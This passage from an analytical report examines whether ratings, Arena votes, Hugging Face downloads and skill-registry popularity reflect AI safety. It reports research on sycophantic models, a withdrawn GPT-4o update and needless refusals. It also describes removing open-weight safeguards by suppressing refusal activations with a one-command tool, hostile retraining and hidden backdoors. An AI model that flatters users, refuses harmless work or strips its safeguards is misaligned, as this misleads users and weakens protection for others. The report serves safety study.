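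In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie maintained that illness in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California, but accepted that it had not fallen significantly relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have helped outside the county. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, that illness had been falling since 1994, and that any benefit should have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles. The outbreak seems a better explanation than the cards.

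The cards may still have prevented some illness. Los Angeles averaged only 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, and numbers that small vary so much by chance that even a real 20% effect would be hard to detect. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a more favourable study, which compared the city with the rest of New York State before and after the city introduced letter grades. That comparison could have a similar weakness, since something else might have changed in the city at about the same time.

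Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings. The revenue finding matters more for rankings, because it suggests that customers care about hygiene when they can see it. The rise in inspection scores is now harder to interpret, because Jin and Leslie had relied on the fall in illness to show that restaurants really had become cleaner. Scores may also have risen because inspectors became more lenient once their grades affected restaurants' income.

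### Safety scores that buyers ignore

Publishing a safety score does not always affect what people choose. In *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*, Li, Chou and colleagues (2021) studied bypass patients in Pennsylvania between 2008 and 2017. The state published report cards that identified surgeons with fewer deaths than expected, and patients posted star ratings on the website Vitals. Li and colleagues used the choices of 10,742 patients to estimate how much each source influenced them.

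An average rating of four stars or more raised the odds that a patient would choose a surgeon by about 37%, compared with a lower average. A good report card had no detectable effect. Li and colleagues mention several possible reasons from earlier research, including that few patients know about report cards and that the scores are hard to interpret.

The effect of star ratings was also modest. The estimates imply that a typical patient would travel only about 1.1 miles further for a highly rated surgeon than for a low-rated one. Surgeons with no online rating had an even larger advantage over low-rated surgeons than highly rated ones did, which is harder to explain if patients were simply looking for good reviews.

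The hygiene cards were simpler and better placed than the surgeons' report cards. Each showed a single letter, which customers saw at the door as they were deciding where to eat. The two cases differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot prove that simplicity and placement made the difference, but both are easy for a marketplace to copy.

It also matters who decides whether to display the result. When Maricopa County in Arizona made its restaurant grade cards voluntary, only 58% of inspections led to an online grade, according to *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016). In theory, more restaurants would have disclosed their grades, because those with an A would post it, customers would assume that the others had a B or worse, restaurants with a B would then post theirs to avoid being mistaken for a C, and so on. An AI marketplace that let developers choose whether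 to show their audit results could have similar gaps.

### What carries over to AI

The first-review effect would probably take a different form on most AI platforms. Model hubs and skill registries mostly show counts, so an unlucky new model or skill would be ignored rather than criticized. The effect could still be large, because the gap that grew in Park and colleagues' data was in the number of reviews, which is also a count.

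A more basic difference is that a vacuum cleaner stays the same after people review it. A developer can update a skill overnight, and the provider of a hosted model can replace it without changing its name. Suppose a skill has 10,000 ratings averaging 4.8 stars, and an update makes it so bad that new ratings average two. After 500 new ratings, the overall average is still 4.67. A fault that users don't notice might not lower it at all. Downloaded model weights are closer to ordinary goods, because a saved copy does not change.

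A platform could solve part of this problem by showing ratings for each version separately. But every update would then start with no ratings, so a good product would risk an unlucky first review each time. Showing the old and new ratings side by side would be a reasonable compromise for small updates.

Inspections are easier to repeat for software than for restaurants. Los Angeles inspected each restaurant about twice a year, whereas a registry can scan a skill automatically after every update. But a scan covers only the files the developer uploads. If a skill fetches its instructions from an outside server, its behaviour can change while the files stay the same.

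Surgeons and makers of smoke alarms rarely want to harm the people they serve, so their failures are mostly accidental. Someone who publishes a malicious skill, however, wants people to install it and so has a reason to make it pleasant to use. The weak positive link between star ratings and test scores for Amazon products might therefore disappear or even reverse for malicious skills.

AI users might be better at spotting visible failures than patients or shoppers are. Medical licensing and product-safety laws exclude many of the worst surgeons and products, and those that remain are harder to tell apart. An open registry can contain much worse listings, and a skill that deletes people's files should be easier to recognise than a slightly below-average surgeon.

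The Florida study also suggests that simple comparisons could mislead about the safety of popular AI products. Highly rated surgeons looked dangerous until Lu and Rui accounted for differences in their patients. Popular skills could similarly look dangerous because security researchers examine them more closely and attackers have more to gain from targeting them. A fair comparison would apply the same tests to popular and unpopular skills, and count a skill's own flaws separately from attacks it attracts by being popular.

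## What people reward when they rate AI answers

Star ratings were at best a weak guide to the safety of surgeons and consumer products. Ratings of AI answers could even favor less safe answers, because the safer answer is sometimes less pleasant. It may tell users they are wrong or decline to help them.

### Flattering answers

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how people rate it. Cheng and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment in the version published in *Science*.

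Researchers first gave 11 models descriptions of things that users had done or were considering. The models endorsed these actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

The three experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined they had written one such post and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the crowd's verdict. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set to either endorse or disapprove of the participant's actions.

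Participants rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. They also became 25% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

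Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", so they seem not to have noticed the flattery, rather than simply choosing comfort over honesty. Much of the harm would fall on the other person in the dispute, who does not rate the answer.

The preference was modest. In the live chats, the flattering chatbot scored 0.46 points higher than the critical one on a seven-point scale. The reported margin of error suggests that a random rating of the flattering chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time.

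Cheng and colleagues explain in the 2025 version that the live experiment also deliberately used ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the critical chatbot gave the worse advice. The evidence of harm is stronger in the other two experiments, where a crowd had already judged the behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

If a developer trains a model on ratings, this preference can change the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

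OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI initially judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not report a test of the thumbs data alone, so it is unclear how much that data contributed.

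User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the users' response over the testers' concerns. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over such problems even when user tests look good.

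This episode involved no ranking, so ratings can make a product less safe even without an early lead to lock in. It was short because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, which let the company replace the model for everyone within days. OpenAI could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

### Refusals

Low ratings for refusals are a bad sign for safety only when the refusals protect someone, such as the target of a planned fraud. Other refusals are mistakes that protect nobody.

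In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 contests from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). A program with 88% accuracy on a test set sorted the answers into types, including *ethical refusals*, which cite safety, law or morality, and *technical refusals*, which cite something the model cannot do or does not know. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged harmful requests.

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Wins | Ties | Losses |
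|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1.2% | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 39% | 46% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| Ethical refusal of a flagged request | 0.8% | 11% | 45% | 43% |
| Ethical refusal of an unflagged request | 1.9% | 7% | 38% | 55% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against normal answers from the other model. The penalty remained after Pasch adjusted for answer length and which model wrote each answer.

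Voters were somewhat more tolerant of refusals when the request was clearly harmful, but those refusals still lost four times as often as they won. One reason may be that the only voter is the person who made the request.

On the other hand, 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to requests that the moderation tool had not flagged, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful requests, so not all of these refusals were needless, but many probably were. A voter who marks down a model for needless refusals is not voting against safety. Newer models still refuse harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology research requests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless ones and 51.9% of the borderline ones.

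People may give little weight to a user's intent when they judge an AI's response. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 480 participants. The way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants judged the response to be, while what the user intended to do with the information explained 0.04%.

In the same experiment, giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Pasch likewise found that longer ethical refusals, which often give reasons or suggest alternatives, won more votes. These findings, and the good results for answers with an ethical caveat, suggest that careful answers need not be unpopular.

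*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that participants were less satisfied with refusals due to a lack of knowledge than with made-up answers. Explaining an occasional refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91. But participants who received these explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied, on average across all responses, than a group that received no refusals.

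The other study, Kireyev (2026) in *RAW*, estimated whether a refusal makes people less likely to send another message. AI models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer another that is almost identical. The study compared such pairs in the logs of 15 models. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. A refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six.

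Votes may therefore exaggerate how much refusals hurt a model in ordinary use. An Arena voter often sees a refusal beside an answer that fulfils the request, while most chatbot users see only the refusal. But sending another message doesn't show that a user is satisfied. In one of Kireyev's datasets, users who persisted were retrying the request that the model had refused.

Some users may move to a more permissive model instead. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modeled this choice using Arena votes and found that strict policies at the leading companies allow weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests.

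### How pairwise votes become a score

Arena converts its blind votes into the Bradley–Terry strengths introduced earlier and reports them on a logarithmic scale, where a model of strength s gets 400·log₁₀(s) plus a constant. If model A's score is d points higher than model B's, its predicted chance of beating B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 70 points corresponds to a 60% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 points to 76%.

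Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 contests, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Each is then 1.5 times as strong as the next, so A is 2.25 times as strong as C. If C's score is 1,000, B's is 1,070 and A's is 1,141. The formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, although the two have never competed.

This design makes early luck unlikely to have a lasting effect. If a newcomer is exactly as good as its opponents but wins eight of its first ten contests by chance, its score will start about 240 points too high. If it then wins half of the next 990, the error shrinks to about 2 points. Unlike in a list sorted by downloads, early success doesn't lead to more success, because the platform chooses the pairs and voters cannot see which model is which.

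Rank can still affect how often Arena shows a model. Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed it to show new and leading models more often. Arena reweights the votes so that this does not bias the scores. Extra contests only make a score more precise. For a model that wins 60% of its contests against one opponent, the margin of error falls from about 70 points after 100 contests to about 7 after 10,000.

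A model's popularity can also affect the votes indirectly. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary chats into contests partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, models had an advantage in these contests if they came from the same organisation as the earlier answers in the chat. People choose the model in an ordinary chat, so this would have favoured companies that were already popular. Arena now estimates this advantage and removes it from the scores, as it does with a similar advantage for the answer shown on the left.

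### Disputes over Arena's scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Arena's practices have favoured a few large companies. These companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In the most extreme case, one company tested 27 private versions before releasing a model, according to the paper's abstract.

Choosing the highest of many scores favours versions that were lucky. If 50 equally good versions each received 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, chance alone would typically put the highest score about 14 points above its true value. In its reply, Arena estimated about 11 points and pointed out that the error disappears as new users vote.

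Private testing also helps a company find the version that voters like most, and new votes do not remove that benefit. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced a change in its rules. Yet Arena does not object to such tuning in general. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". That is reasonable if a score is meant to measure only what people prefer, but the GPT-4o update shows the danger if buyers also treat the score as a sign of safety.

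The critics also object that Arena gave closed models more contests and removed open ones more often. The Decoder reports that Arena had deactivated 205 of 243 models without explanation but had officially marked only 47 as retired. Removals matter because Arena compares many models indirectly. In the example above, the votes connect A and C only through B. If Arena retires B and users' requests then change, A's old results become a poor guide to how A would do against C now.

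Arena disputed several of the figures. The critics had put the share of open models at 8.8%, but Arena put it at 40.9% because it also counted models such as Llama, whose weights are public. It said any company could test as many versions as Arena's system had room for. It also confirmed that it shows the best models more often, to improve users' experience.

Arena's rules have since changed. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026, companies may still test several unnamed versions of a model and withdraw them. If a company then releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that shows a model on Arena before its public release must confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one tested. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. These rules deal fairly well with lucky scores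 and secret substitutions, but they still let companies tune models to voters' tastes.

A different criticism is that a handful of votes can decide first place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python and once on a request for programming projects. Unexpected losses like these affect a score more than expected wins do, but two votes barely change the score of a model with thousands of contests. If a model has 5,000 contests and typically wins 70% of them, removing two such losses raises its score by only about 0.3 points.

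The two versions were therefore practically tied. Buyers should ignore such small differences between the leaders, but the example does not mean that two votes could lift a poor model to the top. Deliberate manipulation would be a bigger worry, and since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

### What a high score says about safety

Voters penalise refusals heavily, but refusals are too rare to affect most scores much. If a tie counts as half a win, normal answers in Pasch's data earned an average of 0.515 wins per contest and ethical refusals earned 0.285. At those rates, refusing 3% of requests would lower a model's score by about 5 points, and refusing 10% would lower it by about 16. Even if every refusal lost, the drops would be only about 11 and 36 points.

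The effect of flattery would probably be small too. If one request in ten asks for personal advice, and flattering answers win 59% of those contests, a flattering model gains about 6 points. That could decide the order of two nearly tied models, but it would not lift a weak model to the top. Flattery is a bigger concern for developers who train directly on votes, because training can strengthen any behaviour that gets even slightly more approval.

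A high score is some evidence that a model rarely insults people, talks nonsense or refuses ordinary requests. It is much weaker evidence of how the model handles dangerous requests, which few voters make. Suppose two models are equally good at everything else, but one writes working malware for anyone who asks. If one request in 1,000 is for malware, that model could win every one of those contests and still lead by less than half a point.

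Votes on single answers also cannot show what an agent does with access to someone's files. Arena has started to measure some of this. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks agents partly by what happens in real working sessions, such as how often they have to retry. In October it added an Alignment Index, which checks such sessions for unauthorised actions and false claims that a task is complete. The index is a separate leaderboard, so a model that does badly on it can still rank first in the votes.

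## Model hubs: downloads, likes and hidden safety

Arena hides models' names until people have voted, but Hugging Face shows visitors each model's downloads and likes before they choose, much as Music Lab showed download counts beside its songs. Use of Hugging Face is very unequal, though published figures differ on how unequal.

### How concentrated use is

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 249 of 714,018 models (0.035%) accounted for 80% of downloads. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, report that 0.0015% of models received 95% of downloads. Hugging Face had a little over two million models at the time, so that would be only about 30 models, which is hard to reconcile with the 249 that accounted for 80% in the earlier study. If Kahana and colleagues meant 0.0015 as a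 fraction, not a percentage, the number would be about 3,000 models, which is much more plausible.

Both figures seem to rest on Hugging Face's public counts, which include repeated requests by software. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used the site's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted at most one download per user per day. The 200 most downloaded models in each week, 2,875 models in all, made up 49.6% of downloads. By this stricter count, about 0.15% of models get half of the downloads, which is still very concentrated but far less so than 30 models getting nearly all downloads.

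Software can also keep an obsolete model's download count high. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which automatically downloads OPT-125M as part of its tests. This probably helps explain why OPT-125M had so many downloads and so few likes in the snapshot by Sayed and Schuldt.

Models often rank differently by likes than by downloads in less extreme cases too. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found a rank correlation of 0.36 between likes and downloads across 66,909 models. In a pair of models, the one with more downloads also has more likes only about 62% of the time. One reason is that the download count covers the last 30 days, while likes accumulate from the day a model is published.

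### Whether the most popular models are the best

Concentration could mean that users have found the best models. Kahana and colleagues tested this on four model families. Each family consists of an officially released model and the versions that other people made by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). All versions in a family cost about the same to run, so a user gives up little by choosing a better one.

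The researchers downloaded popular and randomly chosen versions, got 2,026 of them to work, and tested each on 2,500 questions about science, language, general knowledge, coding and mathematics. They called a version a *hidden gem* if it was outside the top 1% of its family by downloads, was inside the top 1% by score, and scored higher than every version in the most downloaded 1%.

They found a gem in every family for each of the five subjects and for the overall score. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from the best popular version and the best gem.

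| Family | Versions tested | Overall rank of the popular version | Overall: popular / gem | Mathematics: popular / gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 479 | About 57th | 71.6 / 73.2 | 83.5 / 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 650 | 30th | 78.3 / 79.1 | 89.7 / 92.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 280 | 62nd | 55.6 / 69.6 | 40.6 / 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 617 | 41st | 71.3 / 74.7 | 83.2 / 96.0 |

Kahana and colleagues conclude that users do not find the best models, which seems right, but users do avoid most of the bad ones. The popular version was in the top 12% of its family in three of the four cases, and in the top 22% for Mistral. A randomly chosen Llama version would have scored about 60% overall, 11 points below the popular one.

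Some of the gains are also so small that they could be due to chance. Chance typically moves a score on 2,500 questions by about 0.8 points, which is the whole overall gain for Qwen2.5 7B, and the best of 650 versions was probably lucky. The Llama result in mathematics, however, is far too large to be luck.

The researchers blame missing information. Of the 24 gems, 19 had no performance results on their pages and three had results only for unrelated tasks. But the Llama version that scored 96.0% was not among the most downloaded versions, even though it is an official Nvidia model and its page reports results on the same mathematics test.

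#### Finding gems cheaply

Asking every model 2,500 questions takes a lot of compute, so Kahana and colleagues adapted a method called *sequential halving*. Normally, every model answers a few questions, the worse half drops out, the rest answer more, and so on until one model remains. Their version gives all the models in a round the same questions, so that no model benefits from an easy set. It also keeps only 100 models after the first round, because most uploads are clearly worse than the best.

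With an average budget of 50 questions per model, the first round tests each model on 30 questions, and later rounds use progressively more. Over 100 repetitions, the chosen model ranked between 1.6 and 3.6 on average, depending on the family. With the same budget, standard sequential halving chose models with average ranks between 8 and 41. A hub could therefore recommend a tested model for each task with about a fiftieth of the testing that a full evaluation needs, and a new model could be considered before it had any downloads.

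#### A weaker test with sentiment models

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) compared popularity with performance in 500 models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The rank correlation between downloads and performance was at most 0.27, so the more downloaded of two models performed better at most about 59% of the time. After the researchers trained all the models on the same data, several correlations became slightly negative.

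This study probably understates how well people choose. The 100 most downloaded models had over 99.99% of the downloads, so the order of the other 400 depends on very few users. One of the study's examples of a popular model that performed badly was `german-sentiment-bert`, which came 12th in downloads but 266th on a test of English tweets. Its low score on that test does not show that people who needed a German model chose badly.

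### What popular models have in common

Wu and colleagues looked for features that distinguish popular models from unpopular ones. They trained a program to use 26 features to tell the top 10% of models from the bottom 80%, first by downloads and then by likes. Given one model from each group, the program rated the popular one higher about 86% of the time for downloads and 85% for likes.

Documentation length was the most useful single feature. The median was 451 words for models popular by downloads and 234 for unpopular ones. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code.

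None of this shows that writing a longer page would make a model popular. The researchers recorded documentation and popularity on the same day, and developers may add to a page after a model becomes popular. Large companies may also both attract users through their reputation and employ people to write documentation. Wu and colleagues say that their results are not causal.

The sample also leaves out many of the models that early luck would have hurt most. The researchers excluded models with fewer than two likes, which reduced the sample from 967,002 models to 66,909. This removed any good model that never got a second like because nobody noticed it in its first weeks.

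### Models without safeguards

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests. If they publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can change them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that safeguards are much easier to remove from such open-weight models than from closed ones.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. One common way to remove them is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppress it. A tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, reduced this to a single command. People published about 89 such models a month before its release and about 338 a month afterwards.

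Other users had also compressed these models into 8,164 copies that run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but many copies by other people remain. If a moderator removes an original model, its downloads and likes disappear from the site, but people can still use the copies.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a broader definition that includes models that never had safeguards. They identified 11,598 models, with an average of 15,461 downloads and seven likes. The average download count is misleading, because the ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of the total and only 8% had more than 10,000 downloads. The most downloaded model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had about 20 million. It is a general-purpose model that its developer released without safeguards,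 so its downloads are not evidence that users were trying to get around refusals.

Lin and colleagues checked whether their labels matched the models' behaviour by sending 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models. The models labelled uncensored responded without refusing 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the models with safeguards.

The lack of safeguards is often visible to the person who downloads the model. Both studies found many of these models by searching for words such as "uncensored", which publishers use to attract people who want a model that does not refuse. A like for such a model may indicate that its safeguards are gone, as advertised.

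#### What popular developers report

For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, looking for safeguards that a user cannot simply switch off. Six reports mentioned removing harmful material from the training data. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, had published tests of what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model to be harmful. None of the ten reports mentioned training the model to resist such changes.

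Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have used methods without reporting them. Their survey also leaves out ordinary refusal training, so a blank entry does not mean that a model has no safeguards. They did not examine unpopular models in the same way, so their survey cannot show whether popular models are better or worse protected than unpopular ones.

Even a well-protected popular model can be turned into unsafe versions. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining in tests by outside researchers. Even if a defence withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it. Based on 10a Labs' percentages, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the most widely used families, each accounted for roughly 30% of the uncensored models and copies. 10a Labs thinks people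 choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used. Popularity can therefore increase the number of unsafe versions of a model without making the original less safe.

### Popularity and measured safety

None of these studies compares models' popularity with a measure of how safely they behave, and no such comparison may exist yet. The closest result is a minor one in Wu and colleagues' data. Older model files often use the pickle format, which can run hidden code when someone opens the file. The SafeTensors format avoids this risk and was slightly more common among heavily downloaded models, but the difference was negligible for likes. Wu and colleagues suggest that the format matters mostly for loading a model, so the difference in downloads doesn't necessarily mean that users were looking for safety.

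The missing comparison would take little extra work. Kahana and colleagues had already installed 2,026 models and asked each one 2,500 questions, so adding Lin and colleagues' 55 harmful requests would have increased the number of questions by about 2%. The comparison would also need harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

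Within a model family, the official model might well be safer than the hidden gems. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a user who switched from the official Llama to an obscure version that was better at mathematics might also get a model that refused fewer dangerous requests. Popularity would then correlate with safety within each family, but only because the company that trained the safeguards is also the best known.

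A short test can find missing refusals but not rare hidden faults. Thirty harmful requests are usually enough to distinguish a model that answers 69% of them from one that answers 23%. If a backdoor responds to one request in 1,000, a test of 30 requests would miss it 97% of the time, and a test of 600 would miss it 55% of the time. Kadasi and colleagues found that 96% of the sentiment models' pages had no information about bias, risks or limitations, so the documentation would rarely help either.

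Casper and colleagues list safety testing for thousands of models as an unsolved problem, partly because models differ so much in design and new ones arrive constantly. A partial solution is possible because downloads are concentrated in relatively few models. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing a model takes at least ten minutes, so installing 700,000 models one after another would take over 13 years. At that rate, installing the 2,875 models that account for half of the downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data would take about 20 days.

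### Lock-in and turnover

The companies that dominated Hugging Face in 2021 no longer do, which shows that early leads can be lost. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025. These figures credit downloads of an adapted model to the developer of the original, so repackaging by other people cannot alone explain the decline.

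Chinese developers were the new leaders. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, they had 17.1% of downloads, compared with 15.8% for American developers. DeepSeek and Qwen alone had 14%. The concentration of downloads had fallen for several years but began to rise again in 2025, which suggests that each wave of technology produces its own leaders.

This is good evidence of turnover among developers, but much weaker evidence about individual models. Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, to exclude automatic downloads. That rule also excludes older models that people still choose, so the filtered data cannot show whether old models stay ahead. In the unfiltered data, models from before 2023 get a disproportionate share of downloads, which Longpre and colleagues attribute to outdated software that loads models without really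 using them.

Some old models probably do have real users who would find it hard to switch. For example, an embedding model turns documents into lists of numbers so that a program can find similar ones. Anyone who switches models has to convert every stored document again. Developers also build mostly on a small number of models. Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned versions.

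A routing service such as OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to models from many companies, could in principle separate real use from automatic downloads. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter's data as a general measure because the service has a limited range of models and users, and its figures favour models not available through another service.

On the site itself, likes preserve an early lead better than 30-day downloads do, because likes never expire. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had 3,900 likes in mid-2025, and a new model gaining 100 more likes a month would need over three years to catch up. Longpre and colleagues note that better or more efficient versions of a model usually appear well within one year, so sorting by likes would, in practice, lock in the early leader.

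#### A curve in which head starts fade

Bhandari and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about early leads. They borrowed an equation that describes how scientific papers gather citations and applied it to the number of fine-tuned versions of each model. After t months, the expected number is

c(t) = e^(λ·Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The values μ and σ control how soon and how gradually adoption happens, and λ is the model's "fitness". The total eventually approaches e^λ − 1, which is about 19 versions if λ is 3 and about 400 if λ is 6.

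μ and σ drop out of the final total, so the method assumes, rather than shows, that a fast start has no lasting effect on Hugging Face. The researchers also estimate λ from each model's own adoption record. If early luck brought a model more attention and therefore more fine-tuned versions, those extra versions would raise its estimated fitness.

The equation can also forecast badly. From 20 days of data, Bhandari and colleagues predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would have 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Longpre and colleagues, who counted downloads more strictly, found 2.2 billion for the entire site over five years, of which at most about 60 million were for DeepSeek-R1.

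### Ratings, brands and defaults

Even when a model keeps its lead, its early downloads and likes may not be the reason. Kahana and colleagues found that the official versions in the Qwen2.5 3B family had over 80% of downloads. Those versions had a head start, since nobody can fine-tune a model before its release, but they also had a known name and a developer who could maintain them.

Defaults seem to matter a lot. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and the Dolphin family powered 30% of them. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, a program and model registry that made Dolphin available with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, and those for 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, before Heretic increased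 the supply of models, but other things changed that year too, so the timing is only suggestive.

Compatibility may explain another large part of the market. In Longpre and colleagues' data, `lmstudio-community` had the largest share of downloads of new models, at 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek at 9.6%. The `lmstudio-community` account converts models trained by other developers into formats that are convenient to run.

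| Possible cause of a lasting lead | What could separate it from early popularity |
|---|---|
| Brand | Compare downloads in the first hours after release, before a new model has any visible count |
| Default setting | Change the default in some copies of a program and leave the hub's counts alone |
| Compatibility | Offer the less popular model in the same formats and see whether the gap closes |
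| Early downloads and likes | Hide the counts from randomly chosen visitors, or vary the order in which the site lists models |

Hugging Face may already have the data for a test like the one that compared the same vacuum cleaner on two websites. Different accounts often upload compressed copies of the same model. If two copies have the same format and compression, they should work equally well, carry the same brand and pose the same risks. Researchers could check whether the copy that was ahead after a week was still ahead after a year. They would have to account for the uploaders' reputations, for example by taking two accounts and comparing the cases in which one was first with the cases in which the other was.

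## Agent and skill marketplaces: popularity compared with security audits

For agent skills, unlike for Hugging Face's models, several research groups have compared popularity with security scan results. Their findings appear to conflict. One group reports that over 90% of popular skills failed its audit, while another found no critical problems in a registry's 100 most used skills.

### Four scans of skill registries

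*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Its system uses AI agents to look for malicious code, mismatches between a skill's description and its code, and weaknesses that become dangerous when an agent combines several skills. It found nothing wrong with 9.9% of the skills. It approved another 59.8% despite minor findings and gave 30.4% a "conditional" verdict, which covers both small discrepancies and anything that needs human review. The claim that over 90% failed therefore counts every skill with even a minor finding as a failure.

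Guo and colleagues sorted the skills by downloads and divided them into 25 groups of 100. The share of conditional verdicts stayed between about 20% and 35%, roughly the spread expected from random variation if every skill had a 30% chance of that verdict. Within this sample, download rank was a very weak predictor of a skill's verdict.

However, ClawHub listed about 18,400 skills that month, so the sample covers only the top seventh. Guo and colleagues conclude that popular skills are about as risky as obscure ones, although they audited no obscure ones. The most popular skills may also be an exception, because in a separate test of the 20 most downloaded, the same AI model gave only two a conditional verdict. If the true rate of conditional verdicts were 30%, two or fewer would occur about 3% of the time.

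Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They flagged 26.1% as vulnerable. They also compared skills by the popularity of their GitHub repositories (project folders), flagging 35.2% of those from repositories with more than 100 stars and 46.1% of the rest. They suggest that community scrutiny offers some protection.

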